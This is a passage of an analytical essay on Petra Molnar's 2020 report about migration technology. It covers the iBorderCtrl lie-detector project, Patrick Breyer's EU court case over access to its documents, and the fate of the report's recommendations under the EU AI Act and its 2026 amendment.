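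The larger problem for the report is that iBorderCtrl was for travellers with a passport, a webcam and time to register in advance. Many refugees have none of these, and people who cross a border irregularly do not register beforehand. Minkin and Brandner include refugees among the travellers whom iBorderCtrl was meant to process, so Molnar had reason to worry about them. Her objection that trauma can make a truthful refugee look evasive is plausible, but the suitcase experiment did not test it.

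The case therefore only partly supports the argument that governments test technology on people with few rights. The system was intended for use on non-EU citizens, but most of the people tested in the laboratory were white Europeans who had signed consent forms. If anything, the developers tested it too little on non-EU citizens.

### Breyer's lawsuit

Breyer, a civil-liberties campaigner who sat in the European Parliament for the Pirate Party during most of the case, asked in November 2018 for the files on the project's approval and 15 documents that the partners had produced. The REA said that one document was already public, released three with passages blacked out, and refused to release the other 11 to protect the partners' commercial interests. It did not answer the request for the approval files. Breyer sued in March 2019.

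After reading the confidential versions, the EU General Court annulled part of the refusal in December 2021 (case T-158/19, *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)*, 2021). The REA had to deal with the approval files and release the general parts of several reports, such as summaries of the law and of technology already on the market. It had also given no valid reason for withholding the whole file on the project's ethics adviser. The REA had argued that publishing the ethics reports could harm the partners' reputations, but the judges answered that the fact that such a system raises ethical concerns was not a trade secret.

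But the partners kept secret the material that critics would most want to see. One report discussed the risk of stigmatising people, as well as false positives and false negatives. The parts specific to iBorderCtrl stayed secret because the court held that they could reveal valuable know-how to competitors. The quality plan and all four progress reports from the first two years also stayed secret.

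Breyer argued that the public interest outweighed these commercial interests. The judges agreed that people should be able to debate whether such technology was desirable and worth public money, but thought the results that Horizon 2020 projects have to publish were enough for that debate. But Minkin and Brandner wrote in 2024, more than four years after the trial ended, that the results of the tests in Hungary, Latvia and Greece were still not public. Without them, the debate has to rely largely on an experiment with 32 people and a journalist's score.

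The REA also described iBorderCtrl as research that would not lead directly to a working system, yet it defended the secrecy partly on the ground that rivals could use the information when bidding for contracts. Both can be true, since research often turns into products later. The project's status as research therefore helped to excuse it from closer public scrutiny, even though much of that research was kept secret because it might lead to sales.

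Breyer appealed on the question of public interest, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed the appeal in September 2023 (C-135/22 P). But it found two errors in the lower court's reasoning, according to the law firm De Bandt's *Breyer Case*. The lower court had treated the right of EU institutions and governments to see research results as a substitute for public access, although they have to keep what they see confidential. It had also treated a rule requiring researchers to respect fundamental rights as a reason to withhold documents, although the rule does not prove that researchers complied, and people need the documents to check. Neither error changed the outcome, because the lower court had made both points only as additional remarks.

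Each side could therefore claim partial success. In his press release on the appeal, *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, Patrick Breyer stressed that he had obtained many documents and that EU research was not automatically a trade secret. Biometric Update's *EU court rules research can be trade secret in lie detector biometrics* treated the same judgment as a defeat, which is closer to the formal result. The REA and its partners had kept the technical details and the project-specific ethical assessments secret, and neither court had found a public interest strong enough to require their disclosure.

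In EDRi's *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*, Molnar went further than the judges had, saying that the 2021 ruling "highlights the risky nature of border tech experiments". The case was about access to documents, and the court did not rule on whether the lie detector worked or was lawful. It also noted that Breyer had not claimed that the pilots violated participants' rights.

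Breyer said the documents proved that everyone involved knew using the lie detector would be illegal and unethical, and that the partners had misused research money for lobbying. The judgment supports a milder version of this. The judges confirmed that the blacked-out passages in the partners' communication plans dealt partly with promoting the project beyond possible business partners. Breyer had removed the blacking-out from one of these plans himself and put the full text online before the court ruled. According to the summary published by the Court of Justice of the EU, the judges made him pay the extra costs this caused.

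The description of the ethics reports does not show that everyone thought the system illegal. An ethics adviser is supposed to record legal problems, and one of the reports recommends ways to respect fundamental rights. But its recommendations cover a possible commercial phase as well as the research, so the partners were at least considering the possibility that the system would be used in practice.

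## The report's recommendations, their reception and EU law since 2020

The first of the report's ten recommendations would have required governments to show that a lie detector like iBorderCtrl was lawful and did no harm before they used it. Molnar addressed the list to states and international organisations and called it a minimum.

### The ten recommendations

The first recommendation is a conditional ban. It asks states to commit to "the abolition of automated migration management technologies unless and until" they satisfy certain conditions. An independent party must assess the technology's effects on human rights, the technology must be lawful and proportionate, and the authorities must consult civil society and the people affected.

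Molnar wanted to put the burden of proof on states and developers. At present a refugee or a campaign group usually has to show that a system does harm, often without seeing the code, the contract or the test results. If the burden were reversed, a ministry that kept that material secret would struggle to make its case. The backers of iBorderCtrl would have had a strong reason to publish their evidence instead of fighting Patrick Breyer over it in court for more than four years.

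The ban's scope is a problem because Molnar defines automated decision-making so broadly that, on a strict reading, the EU would have to switch off Eurodac until someone had assessed it. The report's introduction goes further and refers, without conditions, to the need to "abolish the use of high risk applications". The recommendations do not set a timetable or specify who would choose the assessors.

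Molnar also wants a freeze on buying, developing or adopting new automated decision-making systems until the existing ones fully comply with international human rights law. This is stricter than the ban in one respect, because it would block even a new system that had passed its assessment until the old ones complied. It would also delay any new software meant to catch wrongly refused asylum claims.

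On law and oversight, the report recommends that states publish registers of the technology they develop and use, and explain why they use it. It says they should also regulate the technology through binding law, draw up plans against the racism it can produce, and set up an independent body to review every existing and proposed system, including those of Frontex and the EU police agency Europol. Molnar adds that governments must start to draw "red lines" around uses that are too harmful to allow, but the recommendations do not name any such uses.

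Molnar also recommends outside monitoring of the UN's refugee and migration agencies, particularly of what they buy and which companies they work with. She wants applicants for public research money to have to show that their technology would not violate fundamental rights. People should also be able to challenge funding decisions, and experts on rights should help make them.

The last two recommendations would give people on the move a say, but they are the weakest on the list. "Technological Testing Grounds" introduces its recommendations by arguing that people who have lived through displacement should steer discussions of whether to use technology in camps and asylum hearings at all. Yet it only asks states to "foster conversations" and "foreground the perspectives" of those affected, and a government could claim to have done both after one workshop.

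### Press coverage and a campaign

Computer Weekly's *Border technologies largely fail to respect human rights* (2020) summarised the report favourably and at length. It repeated two of the report's least reliable claims without checking them: that Britain wrongly deported 7,000 students and that surveillance doubled deaths on the US–Mexico border. It described how the British visa algorithm ended more accurately than Molnar did, but quoted no response from any government or company.

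The clearest official citation is the one in Achiume's companion report to the UN, which says little about how far Molnar persuaded anyone new.

The launch also introduced the Migration and Technology Monitor, a group of journalists, filmmakers, academics and affected communities that investigates border experiments. Molnar (2021) then repeated the argument in *Technological Testing Grounds and Surveillance Sandboxes*, published in the Fletcher Forum, an American journal of world affairs. Much of the article repeats the report word for word. The new material includes a study of AI for border operations that Frontex had commissioned from the RAND Corporation, and early press reports of motion-analysis cameras planned for the Greek island camps. The article ends with a call for oversight grounded in human rights and a role for affected communities, but it leaves out the ban and the freeze,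 which would have required the most of governments.

The report had its best-documented effect on campaigning. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*, Sarah Chander recalled that EDRi began organising groups in 2020 to influence the EU's planned AI law. "Following up from the research conducted by Petra Molnar", they set up a working group on AI and migration, which collected cases of harm and drafted joint amendments. The working group grew into the Protect Not Surveil coalition, which had its own website by February 2023.

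Chander had edited the report. The coalition also includes the Refugee Law Lab, all four organisations whose staff helped edit the report, and one of its three academic reviewers. So the report shaped a campaign, but largely one run by the people who had produced it. The campaign did gain wider support. Statewatch's *The EU Artifical Intelligence Act must protect people on the move* records that more than 160 organisations and 29 individuals signed a joint statement before the European Parliament voted on its position.

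It is harder to establish how much the campaign changed. Alyna Smith of PICUM, a network that defends undocumented migrants, told the European AI & Society Fund that Parliament's position reflected many of the coalition's demands, including some bans, but that the final law was "a disappointment in many ways". This is the coalition's own account, though campaigners have little reason to invent a defeat. Similarities between the law and the report's recommendations are weak evidence of influence, because the European Commission was already using a "high risk" category for AI in a policy paper of early 2020, which Molnar's report criticises for its insufficient coverage of migration.

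The campaigners met some resistance from within their own field. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now, another digital rights group, said some people had argued that migration was neither a digital rights issue nor a priority for the AI law. This objection was about where to spend effort and did not dispute the report's evidence.

### Lie detectors and emotion recognition under the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a short list of uses and puts duties on the suppliers and users of systems it classes as high-risk. The high-risk class includes lie detectors for migration control and software that scores individual travellers for risk, helps to examine asylum or visa applications, or detects and identifies people at borders.

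The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives an example of a lie detector that the Act would allow. A border guard questions a traveller at an airport while software analyses the traveller's words and behaviour and gives the guard a "supplementary credibility indicator". The system closely resembles iBorderCtrl, except that a human conducts the interview. The Act does not itself authorise such a system, which would still need to be legal under other EU or national law.

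The Commission says the high-risk label applies because migrants are often vulnerable and depend on the authorities' decisions, which makes accuracy, equal treatment and transparency especially important. Recital 60 of the Act adds that states must never use AI to get around the Refugee Convention or to deny people safe and effective legal routes into the EU, but a recital explains a law's purpose and does not by itself create a duty.

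However, suppliers of systems labelled high-risk must train and test them on data that meet quality standards, and a company that had trained its lie detector on 32 people would have trouble meeting those standards. If regulators enforce them strictly, they could keep a weak lie detector off the market without a ban. But that wouldn't stop a more accurate one, which Molnar might still want to ban.

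The AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The law firm Freshfields traces the ban to the imbalance of power between the people being watched and those in charge. An asylum seeker facing a border guard has less power than most employees, so the same reasoning would seem to apply at the border. As the Act stands, a border force could use emotion recognition on the people its guards question, but not on the guards themselves unless one of the exceptions applies.

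Extending this ban to borders might not have stopped iBorderCtrl, since its developers insisted that they were not reading emotions. To cover it, lawmakers would have needed to explicitly prohibit lie detectors.

Protect Not Surveil's *A dangerous precedent*, a statement on Parliament's final vote in March 2024, objects that the Act creates a separate legal framework for police, migration and security authorities. cms.hr's summary of the statement, also titled *A dangerous precedent*, adds that European companies may still export tools that are illegal in the EU. Rodelli went further in the interview, saying that the Act lets authorities use even prohibited systems "indiscriminately" against racialised people. The Act does create a double standard, but Rodelli overstates it, because high-risk systems come with duties.

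The high-risk duties do not cover software that forecasts migration from aggregate data because, as the European Commission explains, it does not provide information about identifiable people. The coalition wanted rules for forecasting because a government that knows where people are heading can send patrols to turn them back. It could also use the same forecast to send rescuers.

Inside camps, classification depends on equally small differences in what a system does. A system that tracks identified residents and alerts staff is high-risk, but one that only detects a surge in a crowd is not. Outsiders cannot tell whether Greece's Centaur cameras are high-risk without a proper account of what the cameras do automatically.

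### Assessments, registers and oversight

Public authorities will have to assess the effect of a high-risk system on fundamental rights before they use it. They will carry out this assessment themselves, whereas Molnar's first recommendation was for someone independent to do it. A 2026 amendment also lets authorities reuse parts of the data protection assessment they already have to make, and requires the Commission's AI Office to design a questionnaire that simplifies the work. It is reasonable to avoid duplicate paperwork, but the Greek camps show how important it is that someone checks the assessments.

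The Act also creates an EU register of high-risk systems, most of it open to the public. For migration, the rule reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 49* moves the entries to a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The entries are also shorter. Comparing that rule with the list of fields in Statewatch's *Information to be registered in the EU database of high-risk AI systems* shows what goes missing:

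- Suppliers do not register what data a system uses or how it works.
- Authorities do not register a summary of their rights assessment or their data protection assessment.
- A supplier who decides that a border system is not high-risk does not register the reason.

The Act allows suppliers to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before selling them. The register entry for a border system's test is also secret, and it leaves out the summary of the test plan. Molnar had asked for public registers so that people could find out about experiments, but the public cannot learn about border experiments from this one.

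Some secrecy is arguably justified, since smugglers could use technical details to avoid detection, but it is hard to see why that would cover the name of a system or a summary of its effects on rights. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can at least request documents from the regulators when they need them for their work. The Protect Not Surveil coalition has started its own public record, *Digital Borders Exposed*, an online map of surveillance technology in EU migration policy and the laws that permit it. Molnar wanted states to keep such a record because campaigners can only map what they manage to find out.

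The EU did not create the single overseer that Molnar proposed. National authorities supervise national systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, an existing watchdog for EU institutions, supervises the AI that EU agencies such as Frontex use.

### Which rules apply in late 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the July 2026 amendment, postponed the duties for high-risk border systems by 16 months. The deadline for large EU databases such as Eurodac comes from an older provision, which Eduverse reproduces in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

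| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for new high-risk systems in migration and border control | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Deadline for public authorities' older high-risk systems | 2 August 2030 |
| Deadline for AI in large EU databases, if in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

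As of December 2026, therefore, the AI Act does not ban lie detectors at the border, and its high-risk duties do not yet apply to them. Data protection law still applies, as the Greek fine showed. It is less clear whether authorities must already register such systems. The amendment did not postpone the registration rule, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027, so authorities can argue that they have nothing to register yet.

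Lawmakers gave practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that suppliers need and the national authorities meant to enforce the law were both late, and starting on time would have raised costs. These reasons apply to high-risk AI in general, not specifically to migrants. But the delay gives governments an incentive to buy early, which conflicts with Molnar's proposed freeze. A ministry that puts a system into use before December 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the design.

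The same amendment added bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Lawmakers were evidently willing to reopen the list of prohibited uses, but they added nothing about borders.

### Molnar's later books

Petra Molnar's *The Walls Have Eyes*, which The New Press published in May 2024, took the argument well beyond Europe. Computer Weekly's *Petra Molnar, author of ‘The walls have eyes’* describes the testing of border technology from Greece and Mexico to Kenya and Palestine. A 2025 review on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law's blogs describes Molnar's visit to a defence exhibition in Athens, where companies were selling robot dogs, AI-powered rifles for surveillance towers and AI lie detectors. The reviewer calls understanding the digital border "a vitally important task". Molnar still thought of borders as places for experiments,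 and called them "a perfect laboratory" in the Texas Observer's *‘Tech Doesn’t Just Stay at the Border’*.

*Border Necrotechnics* (2026) has a different emphasis. Its title adapts "necropolitics", the philosopher Achille Mbembe's term for the power to expose some populations to death. In *The Racial Necrotechnics That Lead to Death By Design at Automated Borders*, Molnar (2026) summarises the book's argument that sensors, databases and risk scores help states and companies decide who lives and who dies. On this view, deaths at the border are "the system actually working as designed". Molnar complains that people debating policy in Washington and Brussels avoid these deaths and discuss "risk assessments, proportionality, safeguards, and bias audits" instead.

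Two of those four items, assessments and proportionality, were in Molnar's own first recommendation in 2020, as conditions for lifting a ban. This is not quite a reversal, because the EU adopted a form of assessment without the ban. The earlier report also blamed unequal power and racism. But while better testing might fix a system that is an experiment, it is not much of an answer to one that kills people by design.

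"By design" could mean that officials want people to die, or that they know people will die and carry on anyway. The second claim needs much less evidence. *Sortir des nécrotechniques des frontières* (Guillaud 2026), a sympathetic French commentary, gives a recent example. In late July 2026, tens of thousands of people swam around the breakwaters into Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, and more than a hundred died in waters heavily monitored by cameras and patrols. Within days, 22 EU governments called for stronger external borders. Their response fits the idea that governments accept such deaths in order to control their borders. The deaths fit less well with the argument that surveillance kills by driving people to remote places, since they happened at one of the most closely watched borders in the world.

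Guillaud also attributes to Molnar the view that migration technology remains excluded from regulation. That is too strong, because data protection law already covers the field, but it is roughly true of the AI Act's high-risk duties until December 2027.

The conditional ban recommended in 2020 could still be defensible despite Molnar's change of view. A surveillance tower that detected everyone equally well would pass an audit for accuracy or bias, even if people died trying to avoid it, but it might fail an independent assessment that gave serious weight to the right to life.
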